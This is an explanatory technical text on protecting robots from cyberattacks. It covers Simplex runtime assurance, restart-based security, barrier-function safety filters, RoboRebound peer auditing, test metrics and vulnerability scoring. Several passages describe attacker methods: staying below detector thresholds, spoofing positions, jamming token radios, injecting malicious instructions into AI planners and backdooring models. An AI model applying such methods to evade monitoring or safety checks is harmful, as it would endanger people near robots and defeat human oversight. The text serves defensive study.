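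## Limiting the harm a compromised controller can do

A checker such as RoboGuard is no help if an attacker takes over the computer it runs on, because the attacker can switch it off or send commands straight to the motors. The robot's designer therefore also has to limit the damage that an attacker can do while in control. Defences differ in when they act:

- *Prevention* keeps the attacker out, for example by rejecting an unsigned planner.
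- *Detection* reveals that an attack is under way.
- *Containment* limits the harm while the attacker is still in control, even if nobody has noticed the attack.
- *Recovery* returns the robot to trusted software and normal work.

A separation kernel confines an intruder within the computer, while *runtime assurance* limits the robot's movements. A simple, trusted component checks a complex controller during operation and overrides it when necessary. Kurtoglu, Yucelen and colleagues note in *Runtime Assurance With Stability Regulation* that this lets a designer use a complex or even nondeterministic controller under normal conditions.

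### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is Simplex, which computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. It has four parts: a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple controller that engineers can verify, a monitor that tracks the machine's state, and a rule for switching from the complex controller to the simple one. According to Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, this combination provides the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

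*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. The system runs a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify, then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the system uses a slower program that is simple enough to prove correct, so the output is always correct and usually fast.

A robot's commands are hard to check because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the best one. The Simplex architecture allows any command that would still leave a simple backup controller able to recover the robot. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller can handle. The second controller uses the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747.

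A model in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's article, suggests that three complex controllers with a majority vote are no safer than one complex controller and one simple one. In this model, a program's reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it. With C = 1 and E = 10, one program is 90% reliable. If three teams share the same effort, each program is only 74% reliable, and a majority of them is right 83% of the time. The formula is a simplification, but the calculation favours the vote by assuming that the three programs fail independently.

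### When to switch

The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. The states in which it can do so form the *recovery region*. Foo compares waiting until the machine reaches a forbidden state to braking a car just before it hits a wall.

For the warehouse robot, the simple controller could be a program that brakes in a straight line. The robot needs a distance of

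speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

where the delay is the time between the danger arising and the brakes taking hold. At 2 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s², this gives:

| Delay | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.6 m | 1 m | 1.6 m |
| 1 s | 2 m | 1 m | 3 m |
| 5 s | 10 m | 1 m | 11 m |

With a delay of 0.3 s, the monitor has to switch when an obstacle is 1.6 m away. These distances apply to a stationary obstacle. A worker walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers almost 2 m in the 1.3 s the robot needs to stop, so the monitor would have to switch at about 3.6 m. The calculation also assumes that an attacker can't make the robot go faster than 2 m/s during the delay, a limit the motors' own firmware could enforce.

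A drone has more quantities to keep within limits, such as height, tilt and the speed at which each changes. The designer collects them in a list x and looks for a matrix P such that the simple controller always reduces xᵀPx. The states where this number is below 1 form an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse. If the ellipsoid lies entirely within the permitted states, the drone can't leave it while the simple controller is in charge, so the ellipsoid can serve as the recovery region. The proof applies to the designer's equations, which only approximate the real drone.

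### What to isolate from an attacker

Sha's guarantee holds only if faults in the complex software do not corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and it works correctly despite the faults the designer has allowed for. An attacker will try to break all three conditions. If the monitor and the planner share an operating system, an intruder with root access can change the monitor, starve it of processing time or feed it false sensor readings.

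Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, explain that early Simplex systems were vulnerable in this way because all their parts were ordinary software on one computer. A later version moved the monitor and the simple controller to a separate chip. For the warehouse robot, the trusted part would need:

- its own processor, memory and clock
- code and settings that the main computer can't change
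- a direct connection to the sensors it relies on
- the final say over what reaches the motors.

Putting the safety controller on a separate chip is not enough protection if an attacker can change the controller's program, as was possible on the MiR transport robot with the disabled laser scanners.

Mohan and colleagues' own system, S3A, adds a timing check. Control programs usually take almost the same time in every cycle, so added malicious code shows up as a delay. The researchers tested S3A on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart must keep upright. One control calculation normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the separate chip switched to the simple controller if it took less than 4.6 or more than 5.7. The chip also timed the computer's idle periods, when an intruder might otherwise work unnoticed.

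The timing check could detect an intrusion within 5.7 microseconds. Without it, Simplex needed five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to notice an attacker moving the cart to make the rod fall. (A table in the paper gives 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 per second take 100.) The "malicious code" in the timing test was only a loop of extra arithmetic, so the test does not show how well S3A would work against an attacker who matches the normal timing. Such an attacker would still face the check on the rod and cart.

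S3A suits the warehouse robot's motor controller better than its AI planner, because the planner's computing time can vary. Mohan and colleagues also assume that nobody updates the system remotely, which is untrue of most commercial robots. The monitor prevents only the dangers its designer thought of. The Stuxnet worm damaged industrial motors by changing their operating frequency, and a monitor that ignored frequency would not have stopped it.

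### Restarting before the attacker can do damage

Restarting from read-only storage removes an intruder's code from memory, at least for a while. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, turn this into a guarantee by using the fact that physical systems take time to reach a dangerous state:

1. A separate timer chip restarts the computer. Nothing on the computer can stop it.
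2. The computer starts with its network and other external connections off. Only the simple controller and one further program run.
3. The further program calculates how long an attacker with full control would need to put the machine beyond rescue.
4. It sets the timer to a shorter time. The chip accepts one setting per restart, so an intruder can't change it later.
5. The connections and the complex controller come on and run until the next restart.

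If the machine is already too close to danger, the simple controller stays in charge until there is enough room.

Suppose the warehouse robot has 10 m of clear aisle and takes 2 s to restart. Abdi and colleagues let the motors continue their last command during a restart, so the robot could drive at full speed throughout. If t is the time until the restart begins, 2 × (t + 2) + 1 must not exceed 10, so t can be at most 2.5 s. If the isolated stage takes 0.5 s, the planner can run for only half of each five-second cycle. With a restart of 10 s, which Abdi and colleagues assumed for a small Linux computer, the planner could run only with more than 21 m of clear aisle. Motors that brake automatically when commands stop would remove most of this problem.

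The test results show the same dependence on speed. For a simulated warehouse heating system with a real controller, the safe time was up to 6,235 s, and the normal controller was available 99.9% of the time. For a small helicopter fixed to a stand, the safe time was at most 1.23 s, and availability was 64.3%. In the hardest test, an attacker took over immediately after every isolated stage and switched off the rotors. The helicopter never hit the surface beneath it, but it made no progress along its path.

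A restart doesn't repair the flaw that let the attacker in. If an attack is most likely to succeed in the first seconds after start-up, frequent restarts can increase the danger by repeating that period. Abdi and colleagues therefore also randomised the order in which programs start and run, so that an attack that worked once may not work again.

Researchers have extended Simplex in other directions. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) deals with some physical failures as well as software faults. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) warns that giving each component its own monitor does not make the whole system safe, because components affect one another. Two warehouse robots could each obey their own limits and still block each other in an aisle. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design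 to autonomous systems that use deep learning.

### Safety filters

Simplex replaces the complex controller completely when it switches. A *safety filter* leaves that controller in charge and changes its commands only as much as necessary. Many filters use a *barrier function*, a formula h(x) that is positive or zero in every safe state x and negative in every unsafe one. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. The filter permits a command only if

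dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under the command, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from danger, h is large and can fall quickly. Near the boundary, it can fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it cannot fall. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to stay at least 1 m from a rack, and d is its distance from the rack. Then h = d − 1. If the robot drives towards the rack at speed v, h falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes

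v ≤ α × (d − 1)

With α = 0.5 per second:

| Distance to the rack | Highest permitted speed | Planner requests 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 2.5 m/s | Filter changes nothing |
| 5 m | 2 m/s | Filter changes nothing |
| 3 m | 1 m/s | Filter reduces speed to 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m/s | Filter stops the robot |

The designer's choice of α depends on how hard the robot can brake. Following the limit requires braking at α × v, and the robot can brake at no more than 2 m/s², so at 2 m/s α must not exceed 1. The distance measurements also have to be recent. If they are 5 s old, a robot that was 5 m from the rack when the scanner took the measurement may hit it before the filter responds.

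Like other runtime limits, the filter works whatever caused the dangerous request, provided the attacker can't bypass or change it.

### A correct filter with a false position

Suppose the filter calculates the distance to the rack from a map and the robot's estimated position, and an attacker shifts that estimate back by 2 m. When the rack is 3 m away, the filter calculates 5 m and permits 2 m/s. When the robot touches the rack, the filter calculates 2 m and still permits 0.5 m/s. The filter's calculated h never falls below 1 m, so the condition holds throughout the collision.

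The designer could add a margin for position errors, but it has to cover the largest error an attacker can cause without triggering an alarm. With the cumulative sum detector described earlier, that error reached 2.52 m after 10 seconds and kept growing. Connecting a laser scanner directly to the filter to measure the distance to the rack is better, because the attacker then has to falsify the scanner's own measurements. Abdi and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that sensor values are correct, so runtime assurance still needs the methods that detect and replace false measurements.

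### RoboRebound: robots that check each other

All these designs need a trusted part that can identify dangerous movements. In a fleet, a compromised robot can also do harm without moving dangerously, for example by reporting false positions that send other robots the wrong way. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 published methods for coordinating robots and found some variant of this weakness in every one.

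RoboRebound lets robots check whether their neighbours are following the agreed program. It assumes that an attacker can reprogram the main computers of up to f_max robots, perhaps after brief physical access, but lacks the time or equipment to alter the hardware. Each robot gets two small trusted chips with unchangeable programs. The *sensor node* sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the *actuator node* sits between the main computer and both the motors and the radio.

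An audit works as follows:

1. The sensor node adds each reading to a running hash, as measured boot does with programs. The actuator node does the same for motor commands and radio messages.
2. The main computer keeps the full log. Every few seconds it sends the recent part to nearby robots, with the state of its control program at the beginning of that part and the trusted nodes' hashes, which message authentication codes protect.
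3. Each auditor recomputes the hashes. If the robot has changed, left out or invented an entry, they don't match.
4. The auditor runs a copy of the control program from the same starting state and gives it the same inputs. This is called *replay*. A correct robot's log contains exactly the outputs that the copy produces.
5. If everything matches, the auditor's actuator node issues a token, which is valid only for that robot and for a limited time.
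6. If a robot's actuator node has fewer than f_max + 1 tokens from the last T_val seconds, it puts the robot into safe mode.

Suppose f_max is 3 and an attacker who controls three warehouse robots drives one at a rack. The sensor node has recorded a rack 3 m ahead, and the actuator node has recorded a command for full speed. When honest neighbours replay the log, the genuine program brakes, so they refuse the robot a token. If the robot edits its log, the hashes expose the change. If it requests no audits, its old tokens expire. The other two compromised robots can supply only two of the four tokens it needs.

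An attacker could also falsify the starting state in step 2 to make the wrong behaviour look right, so auditors accept that state only if it dates from start-up or if f_max + 1 robots approved it in an earlier audit. Token times come from the audited robot's own actuator node, so the robots don't need synchronised clocks. The actuator node also limits how often its robot can request audits, which stops a compromised robot from overwhelming its neighbours.

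### Why the attacker gets a few seconds

Computer networks often use a stronger method, Byzantine fault tolerance, in which several computers run the same program and outvote any that misbehave. This *masks* faults, because the system as a whole never acts on a wrong result. Gandhi and colleagues consider masking impractical for robot fleets. One attacker could compromise every copy on the same robot. Copies on other robots would have to send their results by radio within the control loop's deadlines. A compromised robot could also keep moving after the others outvoted it.

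RoboRebound instead promises *bounded-time interaction*, meaning that a robot that departs from its program can affect other robots and its surroundings for at most T_val before its actuator node disables it. The researchers argue that this limit is often enough, since robots need time to cause damage.

Whether RoboRebound acts soon enough depends on distance. If T_val is 5 s, the warehouse robot can travel 10 m before safe mode begins and needs another metre to brake, which gives the 11 m in the table above. Gandhi and colleagues mention warehouse robots that reach 8 m/s, which would travel 40 m in that time. They suggest keeping robots farther apart, but 11 m is a large gap to keep in a warehouse. RoboRebound therefore seems better suited to ending false reports than to preventing a collision with a nearby rack. A safety filter that responds in 0.3 s would complement it, since the filter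 could prevent the collision but would not detect false reports.

### What the tests of RoboRebound showed

The researchers tested an attack only in simulation. In the main test, 25 robots moved as a flock towards a destination in a 100 × 100 m area. After 15 seconds, an attacker took over one robot and sent false positions while posing as other robots, which made the way ahead seem blocked. Without RoboRebound, the honest robots were still keeping away from the destination after 150 seconds. With RoboRebound, the compromised robot briefly disturbed the flock, failed its audits and lost its tokens, and the others finished roughly where they would have without an attack.

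Separate simulations measured the system's overhead with up to 324 robots. No robots crashed, and no correct robot entered safe mode. Most of these runs lasted 50 seconds, so they provide little evidence about how often false stops would occur over a ten-hour shift.

The researchers tested only the trusted nodes in hardware, on a wheeled robot, using chips that cost about €3.16 each. The nodes' programs have 106 and 145 lines of code, short enough to examine closely. In the calculated worst case, with f_max = 3 and ten neighbours, the programs would use 17.28% of the actuator node's computing time and 5.99% of the sensor node's.

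Each robot's log grew by about 0.8 kB a second. Sending that data to four auditors takes about 26 kilobits a second, compared with about 0.15 kilobits a second for the flock's position messages. Gandhi and colleagues rightly call this small in absolute terms, but their robots logged only a few dozen bytes per reading. If the warehouse robot logged ten uncompressed 640 × 480 camera images a second, sending them to four auditors would take almost 300 megabits a second for that robot alone. The researchers acknowledge that such cheap chips would have difficulty handling even lidar data.

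The guarantee also depends on these assumptions:

- *Repeatable programs*: the same inputs must always produce the same outputs. An AI planner that makes random choices would fail honest audits.
- *Spare computing power*: on average, each robot has to replay as many logs as others replay for it. With a large AI model, that could multiply the computing load several times.
- *Secret keys*: all trusted nodes in a fleet share the keys that protect the tokens. An attacker who extracted them from one chip could forge tokens for every robot, much as the fixed key in Unitree's G1 exposed all its owners.
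- *Few compromised robots*: with f_max = 3, five compromised robots could supply one another with four tokens each and never enter safe mode.

Replay shows only that a robot followed its program. If an attacker spoofs the lidar, the auditors receive the same false readings and approve the robot's response to them. If every robot runs the same backdoored model, the auditors' copies reproduce the harmful command, so the robot still gets its tokens.

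### Deciding which robots to believe

Robots can also limit the influence of false reports without auditing each other. In *resilient consensus*, they agree on a value, such as a common speed, even though some of them report false values. Each robot repeatedly discards the most extreme values it receives from its neighbours and averages the rest with its own.

Suppose a robot moves at 1.0 m/s and its neighbours report speeds of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0 m/s. Averaging these with its own speed gives 1.7 m/s. If the robot is designed to handle at most one false report, it discards the highest and lowest reports, and the average of the remaining four values is about 1.1 m/s. A false report of 1.2 m/s would not be discarded, but it could do little harm.

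The method needs many uncompromised robots. Gandhi and colleagues cite a resilient flocking method that requires 4f_max + 1 robots to withstand f_max compromised ones, or 13 robots to withstand three. It also assumes that even the compromised robots move as agreed. Counting also fails if one robot can pose as several (a *Sybil attack*).

Physical measurements can help detect one transmitter posing as several robots. Radio signals from one place reflect off walls and objects in a characteristic way, so if messages from five supposed robots all have the same reflection pattern, they probably come from one transmitter. The methods Gandhi and colleagues describe require a robot to spin in a circle to record the pattern, which is awkward in a narrow aisle. Pajic describes a more gradual use of trust, in which each robot gives less weight to data from sources it trusts less, and an object reported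 only by less trusted sources prompts further investigation.

Trust scores limit how far false reports spread, but not what a malicious robot does with its own motors. An honest robot can also get a low score. If a fleet ignored a robot because its radio was faulty, it might miss that robot's correct warning about a worker in aisle 7.

### When stopping is dangerous

Gandhi and colleagues consider a safe mode necessary for any system that can affect its surroundings. They don't specify what the mode should do, which could range from running a simpler controller to cutting power to the motors. For the warehouse robot, a controlled stop is usually right, unless the robot would block an emergency exit.

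Cutting a drone's motors in response to an attack can do more harm than the attack itself. A drone falling from 20 m would hit the ground after two seconds at about 70 km/h. A walking robot needs continuous balance corrections, and the small humanoid in the experiment that Surve and colleagues cite fell over when its balance loop missed deadlines. Drones and walking robots therefore need a safe mode that keeps controlling them. Abdi and colleagues' helicopter kept flying under its simple controller, and the MARS system brakes a drone and holds it near a hover. A humanoid could slowly crouch or sit down, but the trusted system would have to include the software for this, and balancing is harder to verify than braking.

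An attacker may try to trigger even a harmless stop. RoboRebound's robots need fresh tokens, which they receive by radio, so jamming the radio for longer than T_val would put every robot in range into safe mode without compromising any of them. Gandhi and colleagues discuss a related attack, in which malicious robots surround an honest one and keep it from getting tokens. They consider this unlikely to succeed because robots can usually reach others farther away, but a jammer would block those messages too.

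Restarting the fleet could take longer than stopping it. In RoboRebound's published algorithm, when the actuator node enters safe mode, it deletes its current key and stops passing on radio messages. This keeps a compromised robot from rejoining, but the robot must then get a new key some other way, probably from a person. At five minutes per robot, one person would need more than four hours to give new keys to a fleet of 50.

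A longer T_val would help keep the fleet running through short radio failures, but each extra second lets a compromised robot travel another 2 m. Slowing down before stopping would ease this tradeoff. If the actuator node limited the robot to 0.5 m/s as soon as tokens ran short, the robot would travel only about 3.1 m in the next 5 s, including braking. The operator could then allow more time before a full stop, and jamming would slow the warehouse before it could stop work entirely. However, the actuator node would have to interpret speed commands, which would make its program longer and harder to check.

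## How the frameworks are tested, and what the tests can show

When designers report that a framework stops an attack, they may have proved a property mathematically, stopped the attack in simulation, stopped it on a real robot, or let independent testers attack the robot without success.

| Claim | What it supports | What can void it |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The property holds for every input the proof covers | A wrong assumption about hardware, motion or the attacker |
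| Stopped in simulation | The defence works in the simulated world, often over thousands of runs | Real sensors, movements or delays that differ from the simulated ones |
| Stopped on hardware | The defence works with this robot's real timing and sensor errors | Too few trials, a different robot or an unrealistic form of the attack |
| Withstood independent testers | Outsiders failed with the time and access they had | More time, more access or a route outside the test's rules |

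A proof can hold while the robot is still dangerous, as RoboGuard's does when the checker's map leaves out a worker. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* points out that proofs about AI models often concern one input and one answer, whereas the danger depends on the robot's whole path. Suppose a proof guarantees that a small change to one camera image shifts the warehouse robot's movement by at most 1 mm. At 10 images a second, an attacker who alters every image could still push the robot 60 cm off course in a minute, unless another sensor corrects the error.

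Researchers can repeat a collision thousands of times in simulation and know exactly where the robot ended up. But according to the same survey, simulators often idealise vision, motion, communication delays and safety stops. If the simulated warehouse robot stops instantly, the test leaves out the metre the real robot needs to brake.

The survey therefore recommends three levels of testing. Researchers first run large, repeatable tests in a standard simulator, then check whether the results hold with realistic sensors, and finally attack a real robot in operation. Dangerous tests need safety cages, soft targets, low speed and force, and a separate emergency stop, but these precautions also make attacks easier to stop. At 0.5 m/s, the warehouse robot takes four times as long to cover a given distance as at 2 m/s, so a detector that succeeds at the lower speed may be too slow for normal work.

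Independent testers may try attacks that the designers overlooked. Their failure to break in is stronger evidence of security when they have more skill, time and access. The HACMS red team's failure is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure by people who spent an afternoon on the system and knew nothing about its design.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
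|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal | A harmful plan may count as a success even if the robot never moves |
| Time to detection | Time from the start of the attack to the alarm | The average leaves out attacks that nobody detected |
| Distance before containment | Distance the robot travels from the start of the attack until the defence stops or limits it | A slow test robot makes it look short |
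| False alarms per operating hour | Alarms without an attack, divided by hours of operation | A short test may miss rare alarms |
| Added delay | Extra time the defence needs in each cycle | The average hides unusually slow cycles |
| Missed deadlines | Control cycles that finish too late | An idle test computer makes them rare |
| Task success without an attack | Share of ordinary tasks the robot completes with the defence on | Easy tasks hide the loss |

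The survey recommends measuring attack success at each stage. Suppose researchers attack the warehouse robot's planner 100 times. The planner accepts the malicious instruction 80 times and writes a harmful plan 60 times. The software turns the plan into motor commands 45 times, and the robot enters the forbidden aisle 30 times. The success rate is 60% for planning but 30% for physical results, so a study that reports only the first figure makes the attack look twice as dangerous as a study that reports only the second.

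How fast a detector must be depends on how quickly the attack causes harm. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* estimates that lidar spoofing can make a four-legged robot fall in less than half a second, while satellite spoofing takes 10 to 60 seconds to lead it into danger. A detector that needs one second could therefore help against satellite spoofing but not lidar spoofing. According to the survey, an emergency stop on stairs can also cause a fall, so testers should record what happened to the robot as well as whether it received a stop command.

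Detection times vary widely. Surve and colleagues cite a lidar check that takes 3 to 21 milliseconds and an intrusion-prevention system for ROS 2 that reacts in about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. The warehouse robot would travel up to 4 cm before the lidar check finished and up to 2.4 m before the intrusion-prevention system reacted, and in either case it would need another metre to brake.

Showing that false alarms are rare takes a long test. If a robot runs for five hours without one, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 an hour (at 95% confidence), or six in a ten-hour shift. Testers also need to count missed deadlines separately from measuring average delay. If a security check makes one motor-control cycle in 10,000 finish late, the average delay hardly changes, but a loop that runs 1,000 times a second misses a deadline every 10 seconds.

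Measuring how often a robot completes its tasks when it is not under attack reveals defences that prevent attacks only by stopping the robot from doing anything. A warehouse robot that never leaves its charger has an attack success rate of zero, but it also completes no tasks.

### Why a 99% detection rate can mislead

Australian researchers trained a neural network to detect a man-in-the-middle attack on a replica of a US Army ground vehicle. In this kind of attack, the attacker gets between two communicating parties. The researchers converted ROS traffic into images, and the network looked for the attack's pattern in them. Mobility Engineering Tech's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks* reports a success rate of 99% and a false-positive rate below 2%. The result is older, but it includes both figures, and a detection rate alone is a poor measure of how useful an alarm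 is.

Suppose the detector examines one second of traffic at a time, one interval in 10,000 contains an attack, and 2% of the others raise an alarm. In a million intervals, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No attack | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |

The share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 19,998) ≈ 0.5%

The detector would raise 72 false alarms an hour. If each one stopped the warehouse robot, the robot would stop every 50 seconds on average. The operator would have to investigate about 200 alarms to find one attack.

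Accuracy, the share of all intervals that the detector classifies correctly, is also a poor guide. It is 98% here, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

This result depends on the assumed false-positive rate and attack rate. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, which is also "below 2%", about 9% of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, it would have to be about 0.01%. The attack rate of one in 10,000 is illustrative, since nobody knows how often attackers target robots. If attacks are rarer, a smaller share of alarms would be real.

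Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.0008%, if false alarms were independent. They probably aren't, because a congested network could cause false alarms for minutes at a time. The rule would also add two seconds to the detection time, during which the warehouse robot travels 4 m. It may be less disruptive for the robot to slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarm continues.

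### Attackers who know the defence

The researchers tested the Australian network on the same kind of attack it had learned to recognise. Testing on a fixed set of known attacks shows how well a defence handles those attacks, but an adaptive attacker looks for others.

For example, if 100 test attacks each shifted the lidar position by 50 cm in a single step, the chi-squared test with the 16.5 cm limit would catch them all, but it would miss any attacker who stayed just below the limit.

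In an adaptive test, the attacker therefore solves the problem

maximise harm(attack), subject to alarm score(attack) ≤ threshold

To make the test realistic, the designers give the attacker the framework's design, its thresholds and a copy to practise on. The attacker tries many variations and keeps those that do more harm without triggering an alarm. The testers then report the attacker's success rate after different numbers of attempts, such as 10, 100 and 1,000. If the rate is still rising at 1,000, the test ended too early to show the worst case.

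Testing a defence against adaptive attackers can change how effective it appears, as it did for detectors based on control invariants. RoboGuard held up better in such tests, but the attackers had only a few attempts per prompt.

Searching for successful attacks can also help the defender. Surve and colleagues cite experiments in which small, carefully timed errors in inertial readings made ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, fall in 87% of trials. The researchers also trained a program to look for dangerous disturbances while the controller ran. When the program found one, a safety filter rejected the planned action and saved the case as a repeatable test.

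Testers should also check whether one attack can succeed against both the planner and its checker. If an attack succeeds against each of them 10% of the time, independently, it succeeds against both in 1% of attempts. If both use the same AI model or the same false map, that figure could be as high as 10%. The survey therefore recommends that researchers report how independent a defence is and how much software and hardware users have to trust.

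### Testing a layered defence on a drone

*A Security-Aware Edge Artificial Intelligence Framework for Robust Autonomous Decision-Making* (Silva, 2026) combines several defences on a 1.8 kg quadrotor. A small neural network detects obstacles in camera images. A chi-squared test compares the satellite, inertial and camera data with a model's predictions. A safety filter rejects commands that would make the drone fly faster than 5 m/s, turn faster than 120° a second or come within 1.5 m of an obstacle. It also rejects commands during a sensor alarm. The drone then hovers or circles, and returns home if the problem lasts more than two seconds.

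Silva tested three attacks, each in 20 flights of about five minutes:

| Attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift in the satellite position | 92% | 4.1% | 180 ms |
| Small changes to camera images | 88% | 5.3% | 210 ms |
| Altered inertial readings | 90% | 4.7% | 165 ms |

He also compared the full framework with versions that lacked one or both defences:

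| Version | Detection rate | Unsafe commands | Mission degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security | 42% | High | 0% |
| Sensor check only | 78% | Medium | 1.2% |
| Safety filter only | 73% | Medium | 1.5% |
| Full framework | 92% | Low | 2.8% |

The comparison suggests that the two defences complement each other, and the flights show that a small onboard computer can run them together. But some of the figures are hard to interpret. Silva doesn't explain how a drone without security detected 42% of attacks, though the autopilot's own checks may have caught some. He reports that the framework reduced unsafe commands by more than 85%, but the published comparison gives only "High", "Medium" and "Low", so readers can't check the calculation. He describes the 2.8% degradation as the framework's effect on normal operation, yet his formula compares mission times with and without an attack.

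The false-positive rate, which averages 4.7%, has no stated unit of time. If it applies to each second of flight, the drone would have about 169 false alarms an hour, which would make it almost useless. If it applies to each five-minute flight, the drone would have about one every two hours, which might be acceptable.

At 5 m/s, the drone travels about 1 m during a detection time of 210 milliseconds. That is two-thirds of the clearance the filter is supposed to maintain, and the drone still has to brake.

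All three attacks also entered through software. Silva inserted the drift into the navigation data without transmitting a false radio signal, and changed the camera images digitally. The drone's flight was real, but the test doesn't show how a satellite receiver would react to spoofing or whether a printed pattern would have the same effect as the digital changes. Silva also doesn't report testing an adaptive attacker who kept the drift below the alarm threshold. The security programs ran on the same computer as the drone's AI, and he assumed the attacker had no direct access to it.

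Silva acknowledges that he used only one type of drone and did not test radio interference, malicious firmware or coordinated attacks on several sensors or drones. The results are therefore early evidence, and they come from the framework's own designer. They don't show that the framework works better than the methods he compares it with, because he does not report testing those methods on the same drone with the same attacks.

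### Security scores for three humanoids

Surve and colleagues took a different approach in their 2025 assessment of humanoids. They used a scoring method called RISK-MAP and attacked no robots. The method combines 39 known attacks with 35 defences:

1. Each attack gets a severity, which is its estimated likelihood multiplied by its estimated impact. Attacks that don't apply to the robot count as zero.
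2. Each defence gets a value for how well it could stop each attack, from 0 to 1, and another for how fully the robot implements it. The product e is its effective coverage.
3. The method combines all the defences against one attack:

coverage = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e₃₅)

4. The robot's score is the average coverage over all attacks, weighted by severity.

| Robot | Score | Main weaknesses |
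|---|---|---|
| Digit | 79.5% ± 3.2 | AI that exploits flaws in its goals, interference with timing |
| Unitree G1 EDU | 48.9% ± 4.1 | Unauthorised access, tampering during operation, attacks on the AI model |
| SoftBank Pepper | 39.9% ± 2.8 | Replayed messages, overload, manipulated data buffers |

The inputs came from datasheets, official documentation and an assumed standard deployment. A maker that documents its security well may therefore score higher than one with equally good but undocumented security. The method also can't find an unknown programming error, such as the memory flaw that Laflamme used to take control of the G1 EDU a year later.

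The likelihoods depend heavily on judgement. Surve and colleagues note that nobody had publicly documented a major attack on a humanoid, so they based their estimates on known flaws, threat reports and expert assessments.

The formula in step 3 assumes that the defences act independently, so it can make many weak defences look like a strong one. For ten defences that each stop 25% of attacks, it gives a combined coverage of 94%. But if all ten depend on the same operating system and an attacker takes it over, the real coverage could be close to zero.

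The ranges after the ± signs are narrower than the real uncertainty. The researchers calculated them by running the method 1,000 times, randomly changing the inputs by up to 25%. With so many inputs, errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. If the researchers had overestimated every defence in the same way, these runs would not have revealed it.

Digit's score of 79.5% does not mean that it stops 79.5% of attacks. Surve and colleagues advise against using the scores to rank robots with very different abilities, because a simpler robot may score higher just by lacking vulnerable parts. The method is more useful for finding weak areas in one robot. Digit's overall score is high, for example, but it has a relatively risky path by which an attack could spread from data processing through decision-making to its applications. The researchers rated this path at 0.113, compared with 0.078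 for a high-risk path in Pepper.

### Scoring individual flaws: CVSS and RVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how serious a flaw is on a scale from 0 to 10. In version 3, the basic score for a flaw that affects only the vulnerable component is the sum of two parts, rounded up:

exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

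C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The formula has no term for physical injury. It also gives attacks that need physical access a low value (0.2, compared with 0.85 for attacks over the internet), which suits machines in a locked server room but not machines that attackers can easily reach.

*Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) to address these problems. RVSS raises the value for physical access to 0.62 if the robot works in a public place. It multiplies exploitability by up to 1.5 for old flaws, because makers should already have fixed them. It also adds a safety term to the impact. With the formula above, this term adds about 1.2 points if the robot could damage its surroundings and 2.7 if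 it could injure someone.

| Flaw | CVSS version 3 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorisation in Robotis educational robots | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Command injection in the VGo telepresence robot | 8.8 | 10 |
| Memory error in Universal Robots arms | 10 | 10 |
| ROS 2 program that never quits | 0 | 5.9 |

The Robotis score fell because Mayoral Vilches and colleagues assumed that an attacker would need both access to a nearby network and physical access to a restricted place. This reduced exploitability from 3.9 to about 1.4, while the safety term raised the impact from 5.2 to 6.3. The ROS 2 score rose because RVSS scores shared software on a reasonable worst case, which here is an injured person.

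RVSS doesn't always separate dangerous robots from harmless ones. The researchers consider the slow VGo robot a small safety risk, but the safety term raises its score from 9.0 to 10, the same score as an industrial arm that could injure a worker. The choice of numbers is also open to dispute. The system's developers, the robot-security companies Alias Robotics and IOActive, benefit if customers take robot flaws more seriously.

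A newer version of CVSS, 4.0, came out on 1 November 2023, according to Red Hat's *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release* (2023). SecurityWeek reports that it includes safety in both its supplemental metrics and its environmental metrics, which let operators adjust the score for their own site. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, lists the supplemental safety metric's two main values as "Present", for consequences that are at least marginal under the safety standard IEC 61508, and "Negligible". The security company Tarlogic notes that supplemental metrics don't affect the score. A robot's owner who sorts flaws only by their published scores may therefore still overlook the danger to people.

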